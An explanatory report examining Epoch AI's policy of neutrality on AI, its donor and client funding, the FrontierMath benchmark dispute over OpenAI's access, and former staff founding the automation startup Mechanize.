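# Epoch AI's policy of providing evidence on AI without advocacy

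## What Epoch AI means by neutrality

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organization based in San Francisco. It collects data on artificial intelligence, tests AI models and forecasts how the technology will develop. Governments, AI companies, investors and journalists use its figures. Neutrality here means that Epoch, as an organization, takes no position on AI policy or on whether faster progress in AI is good or bad. Its staff are still free to hold opinions. Neutrality is different from independence, which means that funders and clients don't control what Epoch studies, finds or publishes.

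Jaime Sevilla, now Epoch AI's chief executive, began a PhD in AI at the University of Aberdeen in 2020 and was surprised to find that nobody was systematically tracking trends in machine learning. *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (Henshall, 2024) recounts how he and Pablo Villalobos spent their spare hours going through hundreds of papers and noting how much computing power and data each model had used. Epoch AI's "About" page, *Making sense of AI*, dates the volunteer group that formed around this work to 2021. Early in 2022 the volunteers published a study of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. The study drew wide attention, and they founded Epoch that April.

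Epoch's work still centres on training compute. Leading developers mostly keep this number secret, so Epoch's researchers estimate it from the hardware and the length of the training run, or from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing models. The database now covers more than 3,700 models. Epoch also builds benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned, and it combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on that index. The same issue included an estimate that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, and an experiment in which a model that anyone can download broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for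 about $1,000 each.

### Three commitments

Sevilla set out the policy in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* on 5 June 2025. The statement contains three commitments that readers easily confuse.

Part of Epoch AI's neutrality is a promise to report what the data show and not shape them to fit a narrative. Any serious research body would promise the same, including those that campaign. The promise does not require Epoch to publish everything. It writes private reports for clients and keeps some government work confidential, though Sevilla calls the confidential government cases exceptions.

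Epoch also takes no position on whether advancing AI will benefit society. Its staff are divided, and Sevilla describes the organization as "decidedly neutral on this question."

The last concerns policy. Epoch informs governments but pushes no agenda and makes no recommendations. Its wording has become slightly firmer. In 2025 Sevilla wrote that Epoch would not "outright make official policy recommendations", which left some room for unofficial ones. Epoch AI's *Funders* page, as it stood in late 2026, drops both qualifiers and answers "No" to the question of whether Epoch lobbies or advocates for specific policies. Epoch AI's *For press* now describes the organization as a "nonadvocacy research nonprofit".

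### Where the line runs

Sevilla uses compute thresholds as an example. Some AI rules apply only to models whose training compute exceeds a set figure. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks", and President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10²⁶. Sevilla wrote that Epoch may estimate how many developers a given threshold would cover, and may point out that keeping the scope narrow will require a higher threshold, but it will not recommend one.

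Six days earlier, Epoch had published such an estimate in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The researchers projected the size of each year's largest training run from spending on hardware, the hardware's performance per dollar and the length of the run. They then distributed compute across the year's other models in the pattern seen since 2010, with a few models close to the largest and many far smaller, and counted how many exceeded each threshold. The first model in their data to pass 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. On current trends, they expected about 30 models to have passed it by the start of 2027 (10 in the low scenario, 80 in the high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. They concluded that regulators who rely on a fixed threshold must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

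Lennart Heim, one of Epoch's founders, went further after moving to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying the general-purpose models that deserve oversight, which is a view about how to regulate. Epoch's report says that a narrow rule would need a higher threshold, but leaves readers to decide whether they want a narrow rule.

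The form is sound, but neutrality also depends heavily on which "if" Epoch chooses to examine. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, so a rule at 10²⁶ can miss strong models. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. A higher threshold exempts more developers, but it also lets more capable models through. Sevilla's example mentions only the effect on scope, which an opponent of broad regulation would raise. His rule allows Epoch to publish the other estimate as well, and a reader judging its neutrality should check whether it does.

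Epoch will take on projects that might speed up or slow down AI, provided that their primary purpose is public understanding. FrontierMath and Epoch's studies of what might hold back the growth of AI models both qualify, even though developers can learn from them. This rule resembles the doctrine of double effect in moral philosophy, which permits an act with a harmful side effect that the agent foresees but does not intend. But the doctrine also requires the good to be large enough to justify the harm, and Sevilla's statement does not include this requirement. Read literally, the statement would allow a project that sped up AI a great deal for a small gain in understanding.

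In practice Sevilla has also weighed the effects of Epoch's work. In 2024 he told Filan, in episode 37 of the AI X-risk Research Podcast, that a better understanding of AI "naturally helps people build better AI". He thought companies already knew most of what Epoch publishes, and he described the remaining risk as a trade-off against a better-informed public. In 2022, a member of the team recalled at least three occasions when Epoch had dropped a project or cut information from an article to avoid drawing attention to a topic. Such caution may well be wise, but it means considering a project's likely effects as well as its purpose. It also qualifies the promise about data, because Epoch may leave out information based on its judgment of the consequences, even if everything it publishes is accurate.

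### Signed opinions

Epoch encourages its staff to express views in public that it will not express as an organization. It distinguishes their views from its own mainly by labeling them. *Announcing Gradient Updates* (Erdil 2024) launched a weekly newsletter intended to be less formal than Epoch's papers. The newsletter's first issue covered a contested subject, the effect of US export controls on Chinese AI. According to the notice at the top of Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates*, the posts give their authors' views and are "not necessarily endorsed by Epoch as a whole", unlike its formal reports. Speakers sometimes add their own label. When Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch's insights team, discussed existential risk in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert 2026), he began with the word "personally".

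The labels matter, for example, with AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. One Epoch model estimated a 50% chance that, by 2033, AI would be able to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Sevilla told Henshall that his colleagues' personal predictions for the same event ranged from a decade to a century away. A reader who took 2033 as Epoch's official forecast would have wrongly assumed that its staff agreed on that date.

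The separation is not complete, and probably cannot be. Many of the same people write both the formal reports and the opinion pieces, and both appear under Epoch AI's logo. Staff judgment also enters the reports. For the threshold study, Epoch AI asked 13 employees in March 2025 how much would be spent on the largest training run of 2028 and how many models would come near the largest run of 2027. The study's scenarios roughly match their average answers. Forecasters need some such judgment where historical data runs out, and Epoch AI discloses its use here, so readers with other expectations can change the inputs.

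### The argument for taking no side

Sevilla argues that, by default, most information about AI would stay with a few people inside the companies that build it, while officials, journalists and outside researchers would get only part of it, and late. He thinks decisions will be better on average if everyone knows more, though he adds that he will not agree with every decision Epoch's work informs. His argument depends only on the claim that factual mistakes do more harm than good across all the people who act on them, which a later section discusses.

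Neutrality also makes the information usable by people who distrust one another. If Epoch campaigned for a pause in AI development, its compute estimates might be just as accurate, but opponents of a pause would have a reason to discount them, and the two sides would go back to arguing over the numbers instead of what to do. And because Epoch's staff are divided, any official position would commit some of them to a view they reject.

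People with opposing views on AI use Epoch's data. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) called for the United States to reach superintelligence ahead of China, while *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, described how such a race could end in human extinction. Both drew on Epoch's data. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since cited Epoch's figures on company revenue. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, presented trends in Epoch's capabilities index alongside his company's own training data. People with very different plans therefore find the numbers good enough to use, though this does not show that the numbers improved any of the plans.

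When Epoch launched in 2022, its stated mission was to clarify when and how transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with as large an effect on society as the industrial revolution. It said it hoped to help grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers who were making decisions about AI strategy. Today Epoch AI gives its goal as improving society's understanding of the "drivers, progress, and impact" of AI, "neutral to any specific agenda". Its subject has widened from the arrival of transformative AI to AI as a whole, and its audience from people deciding AI strategy to the public. The explicit promise of neutrality came with that wider audience, which needs it more than a small group of readers who already share a concern.

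### Whether measurement can be neutral

Philosophers of science have long objected to the idea that researchers can supply facts and leave all the values to others. Richard Rudner made the argument in 1953, and Heather Douglas developed it in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000). Evidence never makes a claim certain, so a scientist who accepts or rejects one must decide how much evidence is enough. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but more misses, so the right standard depends on how bad each error would be, which is a value judgment. Douglas showed that scientists face this problem well before they reach a final conclusion. In dioxin studies, pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Routinely calling borderline slides cancerous protects public health but risks needless regulation, and routinely calling them non-cancerous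 does the reverse.

Let *F* be the loss from a false alarm, *M* the loss from a miss, and *p* the probability that the claim is true. Treating the claim as true has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). This threshold is one half when the two losses are equal and one tenth when the loss from a miss is nine times as large.

Epoch AI faced this choice when it counted the models at or above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Its count, which runs to mid-2025, listed 33 models estimated to meet the threshold. Its researchers believed that another 22 fell below it but could not confidently rule them out. Someone who thinks that missing a dangerous model is far worse than burdening a harmless one should include every model with even a modest chance of meeting the threshold, which could bring the total to as many as 55. Someone who worries equally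 about both errors should stay with 33. If governments expect too few models, they risk having too little capacity to enforce their rules or burdening too many developers, according to the outside forecast *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025).

The standard reply comes from Richard Jeffrey, who argued in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let decision-makers weigh the consequences of error. Much of Epoch's practice follows this advice. It published the 22 doubtful models alongside the 33. It reported that estimates of compute from benchmark scores miss the true value by a factor of 2.2 on average. In a related database, it labels each record "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", meaning accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 30 respectively. Since November 2026, its capabilities index has also made it possible to compare models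 in terms of probability, such as a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

Jeffrey's reply helps a great deal, but researchers have to make some choices before they can assign any probability. Epoch had to decide what counts as one model, and it left out fine-tuned variants, partly because of how it expected the EU to apply its law. Journalists and officials will also quote the 33 and leave out the 22. Error bars help least when the errors mostly run in the same direction. IT之家 reported McCandlish as saying that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. If that holds for Epoch's estimates, its counts have unintentionally made compute thresholds look broader than they are.

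None of this refutes the commitment to honest data. In a 2009 book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, Douglas distinguished two roles for values. She argued that values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but must never replace evidence, as they do when a researcher accepts a claim because it would be convenient. Sevilla's promise not to fit data to a narrative rules out the second use and is compatible with the first. But Epoch cannot promise figures free of value judgments, and phrases such as "We study facts without an agenda", from its "About" page, come close to promising that.

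Roger Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007) deals with the next step, from findings to policy, and describes four roles for scientists. A pure scientist takes no interest in how anyone uses the results. A science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions. An issue advocate tries to narrow their options to a preferred one. An honest broker sets out the range of options so that others can choose according to their own values. Pielke thought that facts alone can settle a matter when people share a goal, as when a tornado is approaching and everyone wants to survive, but not when their goals conflict, as they do over abortion. AI policy involves both kinds of question. Hardly anyone wants criminals to have better hacking tools, but people differ deeply over how much risk to accept for faster progress.

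Epoch is closest to the science arbiter, and it fits that role well when the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology hires it for advice. It comes close to honest brokering in the threshold report, though the report offers only two options, coping with more models or raising the threshold. McCandlish's suggestion that rules should also depend on what models can do would add a third. One important difference from an arbiter is that Epoch chooses most of its questions itself. Sevilla says it has an "opinionated view" of which questions matter, and credits that view for Epoch's early work on the looming shortage of training data.

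Researchers can influence a debate by choosing which questions to study. Pielke warned of "stealth issue advocacy", in which experts pursue an agenda under cover of science. A sign of this at Epoch would be a series of questions whose answers always helped the same side. Its recent output has no such pattern. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, which helps the case for expecting rapid upheaval. A month later, in a report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, researchers gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch's own offices and found that none met the standard for an employee, which helps the case for doubting that upheaval is near.

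Epoch AI's choice of subjects is still tilted. It offers journalists comment on scaling, capabilities, hardware, industry, adoption, geopolitics and economic growth, but its list of topics does not include discrimination, privacy or copyright. People on all sides of the debate over how fast AI should advance can use Epoch's data, but those who think speed is the wrong thing to worry about will find much less of use to them.

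## Who pays Epoch, and the FrontierMath dispute

Epoch can take no side on AI policy and still depend on its donors and clients. One grantmaker supplies nearly all of its donations, and several of the companies whose models it tests are also clients. The strongest challenge to its independence concerned FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI commissioned.

### How OpenAI's role came out

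Epoch introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written unpublished problems for it, so that none could be in a model's training data, and the best models solved about 2%. Epoch's paper on the benchmark did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI presented a new model, o3, with a score of 25.2%. Epoch revised the paper the same day and added a footnote thanking OpenAI for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* (2025).

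The footnote did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions. In January 2025 a contractor on the project, writing as Meemi on the forum LessWrong, complained that the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologized. He said Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier (Meyer, 2025, *'Manipulative and disgraceful'*). He also said that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train models on them.

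Epoch set out the terms a few days later in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025). OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It also had the solutions, except those for a planned holdout set of 50 problems. Epoch would withhold these solutions from developers so that it could check their results independently, and OpenAI would receive only the problem statements. Epoch could test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

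This account differed from Besiroglu's on the contract. In this account, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly and asked for it before the November launch, but nothing in the agreement stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. The two accounts can both be true, since Epoch could have mentioned an AI company without naming OpenAI, and Besiroglu himself said that some of the mathematicians had heard that much. The later account still puts more of the blame on Epoch, because it means Epoch could have told every contributor that an AI company was paying, which was the fact most likely to matter to them.

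The accounts of the holdout set are harder to reconcile. Besiroglu said Epoch already had an "unseen-by-OpenAI" set that allowed independent checks. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's 25% score for o3, which was already making news, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until the set was ready. OpenAI was also going to receive the problem statements, so the set would not be unseen.

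### What critics objected to

The complaint on behalf of the contributors applies regardless of what OpenAI did with the problems. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep their problems confidential, and most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to Meemi's post. Epoch conceded that some might have refused to take part, or asked for more money, if they had known that a leading AI developer would own the results.

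OpenAI could run its models on FrontierMath as often as it liked while its rivals could not, which raised doubts about its scores. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the company, told Fortune that OpenAI should reveal how far this gave it a competitive advantage and whether it had trained "directly or indirectly" on the material. Even without training on a benchmark, a developer can try many versions of a model, or many ways of running one, and keep whichever scores best. That score will then overstate how well the model handles new problems. The verbal agreement, as Besiroglu described it, covered only training. Nat McAleese of OpenAI went further and wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all, but his assurance covers only those two models, and outsiders cannot check it.

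Other critics would have objected even if every score had been honest. Difficult problems with checkable answers are scarce, and a company that can test its experiments on them every day quickly learns which experiments work. Anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast will count that as a harm. Epoch's policy permits work that speeds up AI if the main purpose is public understanding, and a later section discusses whether public measurement has that effect. But OpenAI's exclusive access, which was part of the deal that got the benchmark built, did not directly add to public understanding.

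### What the tests found

On 18 April 2025 Epoch published its own test of o3. The model scored about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*), well short of the 25% OpenAI had announced.

The gap does not show that OpenAI cheated. Epoch tested the released model, not the one OpenAI had demonstrated in December. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had since made o3 cheaper to run and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* (2025). The set of problems had also grown. Techstrong.ai's *Nobody's Perfect* (2025) quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, as saying in December that the higher score needed "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let a model do far more computation on each problem. Glazer pointed out that OpenAI had given two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of at least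 25%. He did not know exactly what explained the higher one, but was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model.

So Epoch's result was close to the lower figure, and it corrected an impression that Epoch's funder had created. The result could not show whether access to the problems had helped OpenAI. To test that, Epoch would have to compare a model's score on the held-out problems with its score on the rest. A commenter on the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* noted that Epoch did not seem to have published this comparison.

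Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 Pro's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its results on problems whose solutions were held out. By then OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in the original set, Tiers 1–3, and the solutions to 237. In Tier 4, a later and harder set, it had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and neither the statements nor the solutions of the other 20. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the held-out ones. Epoch reported that neither difference was statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had also done better on the held-out Tier 4 problems, solving 50% of them and 18% of those OpenAI had, according to Epoch AI's *New record on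 FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

These figures show no sign of large-scale cheating, but the test is weak. Tiers 1–3 had only 53 held-out problems, and a 95% confidence interval for the ten-point gap runs from about −5 to +25 points, so the data are compatible with either no advantage or a big one. The held-out problems may also be easier or harder than the others. Epoch could allow for that by running a rival's model on the same two groups and comparing the gaps.

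OpenAI's rivals have since matched any advantage it gained on the benchmark. The online encyclopedia entry *FrontierMath* (systems-analysis.ru, 2026) gives scores on a corrected version of the benchmark from July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87.0% on Tiers 1–3 and 87.8% on Tier 4, while OpenAI reported 89.0% and 83.0% for its GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Reforms, and a benchmark full of errors

In January 2025 Epoch promised to give future contributors access to information about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose such arrangements publicly without waiting for complaints. It has kept the promise of public disclosure on FrontierMath. It published how many problems and solutions OpenAI has alongside GPT-5.4's scores, and the benchmark's web page carries a permanent notice of the funding and the exclusive access. It is harder for outsiders to check what contributors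 are now told before they sign up.

Epoch also got better terms. For Tier 4, which it completed in June 2025, it withheld 20 of the 50 problems entirely. In January 2026 it launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved math problems, with support from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Epoch owns this collection, and there is no answer key for a sponsor to obtain. Epoch sells access to the verifiers, the programs that check a proposed answer, and according to systems-analysis.ru, OpenAI was the only buyer as of July 2026. OpenAI can therefore check its models' attempts privately while other developers can't, though this time they can buy the same access.

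Errors in the problems affected far more of the benchmark than any leak is known to have done. In May 2026 Epoch announced in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human reviewers had gone through them, Epoch released a second version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed, a total of 147 of the original 350, or 42%. There had been an early warning in the benchmark's original paper, for which a second review of a sample of 35 problems found two wrong answers and six cases of missing assumptions.

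If an answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit, so the old scores probably understated what the best models could do. The errors also make the comparison between held-out and other problems less reliable. They might help to detect leaks, because a model that gave the same wrong answer as the key would probably have been exposed to it.

Epoch AI lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 work for OpenAI, which is presumably this review. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because fixing broken problems tends to raise scores, though it raises them for every developer's models. Epoch also published an error rate that was embarrassing to both itself and OpenAI, which owned most of the problems.

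Epoch has since begun to audit other organizations' benchmarks. Stewart announced Benchmark Reviews in October 2026 as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Readers can filter Epoch's catalogue for benchmarks that its reviewers verified, found flawed, or had too little information to judge. The need for such reviews is obvious from what Epoch found in its own work. Epoch also builds benchmarks for paying clients, so the reviews make it a judge of competing products.

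### Donors

FrontierMath was commissioned work, but most of Epoch's funding comes from donations. As of November 2026, its donor list included amounts for eight donors, totaling $50,056,707 since 2022.

| Donor | Total listed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% |
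| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% |

Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gave Epoch $22.7 million in October 2026, by far the largest grant Epoch has received. But Coefficient Giving was Epoch's main funder long before then, and it would still account for 92% of the listed money without that grant.

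The total leaves out gifts under $70,000 and a Schmidt Sciences grant whose amount Epoch doesn't disclose. More importantly, it leaves out client fees. Epoch AI says that grants and donations supply most of its funding, but it doesn't publish what each client pays, so outsiders can't work out how much of its budget comes from OpenAI or from AI companies as a group. That is the most useful missing number for judging its independence from the industry.

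### Clients and investments

Epoch has worked for four leading AI developers. Besides its work for OpenAI, it has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and it ran a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024. Its government clients include the EU AI Office, the UK's science and technology department and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British research funder. Two investment firms, Bridgewater's AIA Labs and Sequoia Capital Global Equities, have paid for advice or research. Epoch says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants would, so that charitable money does not subsidize its clients, and it puts any profit into its public research.

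When Epoch considers a client, it asks, among other things, whether it will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs". This is a good rule, but it would not have prevented the FrontierMath dispute. Epoch was free to test any model and publish the score, as it did with o3, but it could not say who had paid. Its separate commitment to disclose sponsorship and data access now addresses that problem for work with industry. Neither commitment has much effect on private reports, which readers never see.

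Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within what it describes as a diversified portfolio. The reasoning is that these stocks should do well if AI advances quickly, so Epoch would have more money when its work matters most. This makes sense as a hedge, but it gives an organization with no position on whether faster AI progress is good a financial stake in the companies that would profit from it. Epoch's reports on chips, revenue and demand are also the kind of research that investors pay for. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* already disclosed the holdings in early 2025, but neither that page nor its successor names the stocks, gives their value, or explains whether Epoch restricts trading before it publishes, which readers would need to know to judge whether the conflict is trivial.

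### Whether shared funding undermines independence

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the field more broadly. The essay responds to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that had called on AI companies to admit independent evaluators. Bak-Coleman argues that the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities that pay the evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. Many of the organizations grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and includes many donors concerned about AI. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies and a friendly charity backed the groups that inspected oil companies.

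The essay's text does not name Epoch, and its target is inspectors who would work inside AI companies, which is not Epoch's usual role. But much of its description fits Epoch. Coefficient Giving's main backers are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also finances much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some donors have since moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and answers that the problem lies in the structure, not in anyone's intentions. The essay proposes using METR's test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. METR, an evaluator, has itself been a client of Epoch's.

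Epoch can point to its disclosures and the variety of its clients. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic are competitors, so a result skewed to please one would harm the others. Investors lose money on figures that are too high or too low. Epoch has also published findings that its funders must have disliked, including the o3 score.

This is a fairly good answer to the charge that AI companies control Epoch, but a weak one to concerns about donors, because having varied clients doesn't diversify Epoch's donations. Coefficient Giving could influence Epoch without giving it instructions. Epoch gets 95.6% of its listed donations from Coefficient Giving, so it has a strong reason to consider that donor's interests, which would affect its choice of topics more than its numbers. Disclosing the funding helps readers look for this influence but doesn't remove its cause. AI companies could also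 influence Epoch by controlling early access to their models. OpenAI let Epoch test GPT-5.4 before its release, and a developer that disliked Epoch's results could stop offering such access.

How much this should worry readers depends on which of Epoch's products they are using. Anyone can download Epoch's benchmark results, check where each one came from and dispute it, so someone could well catch a biased figure. But Epoch has published only twelve of FrontierMath's 338 problems. For the rest, outsiders have to trust Epoch that the questions are sound, the answers are correct and the holdout set has been held out, and its record on those three points is mixed, as described above.

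## Staff opinions and the founding of Mechanize

Like donors and clients, Epoch's staff could influence its work. They have strong views about AI, and some have left to act on them. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, the associate director who had apologized over FrontierMath three months earlier, announced Mechanize, a company whose goal was to automate all work. His co-founders, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, were also Epoch researchers.

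### What Mechanize set out to do

In its launch announcement, Mechanize said it would build "virtual work environments, benchmarks, and training data" to make full automation of the economy possible. Its main product is a simulated workplace for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. The agent gets a computer with an email inbox, a chat program, a code editor and a browser, and a job such as finding the fault in an application. The environment grades the result, and reinforcement learning then makes the behaviour that earned high grades more likely. Besiroglu compared the work to creating "a very boring video game", according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. Mechanize does not train models itself and describes its customers as "the leading AI labs".

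The founders expected most of AI's value to come from ordinary labor and not from "geniuses in a data center", a phrase associated with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They thought current models were too unreliable, and too poor at long tasks, to capture that value. They put the world's wages at about $60 trillion a year and thought automation would bring explosive growth and much higher living standards, which they wanted as soon as possible. In a 2025 interview with the New York Times, Barnett estimated that this automation was 10 to 20 years away, while Besiroglu and Erdil estimated 20 to 30.

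Besiroglu argued that wages would rise because people would be worth more in roles that AI could not fill. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) also reports his fallback argument that people have other income, such as rents, dividends and welfare payments. The fallback matters more than the main argument because AI could fill every role if Mechanize achieved its goal. But most people have little income from property.

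Accounts differ on who left Epoch and when. According to Dyos, Barnett had already left by the launch, while Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for "another month or so". In June, Sevilla wrote that Besiroglu "and three other employees" had left to create Mechanize. The fourth person may have joined without being a founder, but Sevilla named only Besiroglu.

### From startup to Google

Mechanize started with software engineering. In April 2026 it raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, selling less than 2% of the company. Its investors included Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The next month it released GBA Eval, a test that gives an AI agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator, which is a program that runs the handheld console's games on another computer. The company argued that public tests sometimes overstate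 and sometimes understate how well models can program, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026).

In August Google was discussing a deal with Mechanize worth about $1.5 billion, three times the startup's April valuation. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026), Google would take a non-exclusive license to Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff. Google's coding agents had a reputation for trailing those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* compares the plan with Google's 2025 deal for the coding company Windsurf, reported at $2.4 billion. Unlike that deal, which gave Google a product for programmers, this one would give it technology for training the underlying models.

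*谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), published by the Chinese portal 新浪网, reports that Google had completed the deal by 12 September and that Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed him at Google DeepMind from August. The $1.5 billion figure dates from the talks, when the terms could still change. Besiroglu, an Epoch co-founder, now works for a company that has been Epoch's client and whose models Epoch tests.

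### Whether the company speeds up dangerous AI

Holly Elmore, who heads the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu that his plan was "the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI" and called him a traitor. Other critics argued that an agent that can work for long periods and recover from its mistakes is as useful in an AI lab as in an ordinary office. They doubted that anyone could automate the whole economy without also automating AI research, which would hasten systems that nobody yet knows how to make safe. One also worried about the political consequences, arguing that people usually gain more by trading with others than by robbing them, partly because other people's labor is valuable. If labor lost its value while land and capital kept theirs, this critic argued, people who have only their labor would lose some of their protection against being robbed.

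Mechanize's founders find the arguments for expecting an AI catastrophe weak and think that delaying AI would deprive the world of a great deal of prosperity. Erdil has argued on a podcast that companies can train an AI system to have the preferences they want, whereas with human workers they can only choose whom to hire. Other defenders thought the critics were taking the company too seriously, since startups with enormous ambitions usually fail.

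That last reply is much less convincing now. Mechanize found customers among the leading labs, and then Google wanted its staff and technology. The announcement's contrast between ordinary labor and "geniuses" also means less in practice, since the company began with programming, which is a large part of AI research. It is still hard to say how much Mechanize has sped anything up, because AI labs build training environments of their own and Google could have improved its coding models in other ways. The deeper disagreement is about Erdil's claim. If developers can reliably choose an AI system's preferences, faster automation is much less dangerous, but many safety researchers doubt that they can.

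### Work that donors had paid for

Some critics accused the founders of building a business on research funded by charity. One first said the money had come from people who wanted to slow AI down, then corrected this to people who wanted to understand trends in AI to make it safer. Barnett denied the accusation, saying that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding and did not plan on "meaningfully making use of benchmarks, datasets, or tools" from his previous jobs. A critic replied that "meaningfully" allowed a lot of leeway. Barnett objected that nobody had offered evidence and that people kept treating the accusation as credible after he had denied it.

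He was right about the evidence, but the subject matter did overlap. In its June 2025 statement, Epoch AI mentions pilot benchmarks for software engineering and remote work, which are close to what Mechanize later built. This does not show that the founders reused anything, but they will have carried over general know-how, which Barnett's denial about benchmarks, datasets and tools does not cover.

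An Epoch employee saw nothing wrong with that, since people will naturally use what they learn in a job for the purposes they think best. Critics pointed out that doctors and lawyers accept limits on how they use what they learn. They also feared that people would speak less freely to forecasters who might later start a company. But a general rule against using knowledge in ways its source would dislike goes too far, because it would also apply to people who left OpenAI over safety and have drawn on their experience to criticize it.

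A narrower proposal is a waiting period like those in government, where officials often may not take certain jobs for a set time after they leave. Such rules are meant to prevent even the appearance that someone used a public post for private gain, so they apply without proof of misconduct. The commenter who raised the idea imagined a lawyer who trains for several years at an environmental charity and then moves straight to a timber company for much more money. The comparison only partly fits Epoch, because an environmental charity has opponents and Epoch says it takes no side. A neutral organization would need a rule that applies regardless of the new employer's cause. The rule could, for instance, bar former staff for a year from selling tests to companies whose models they had evaluated, whether they left for a startup or a safety group.

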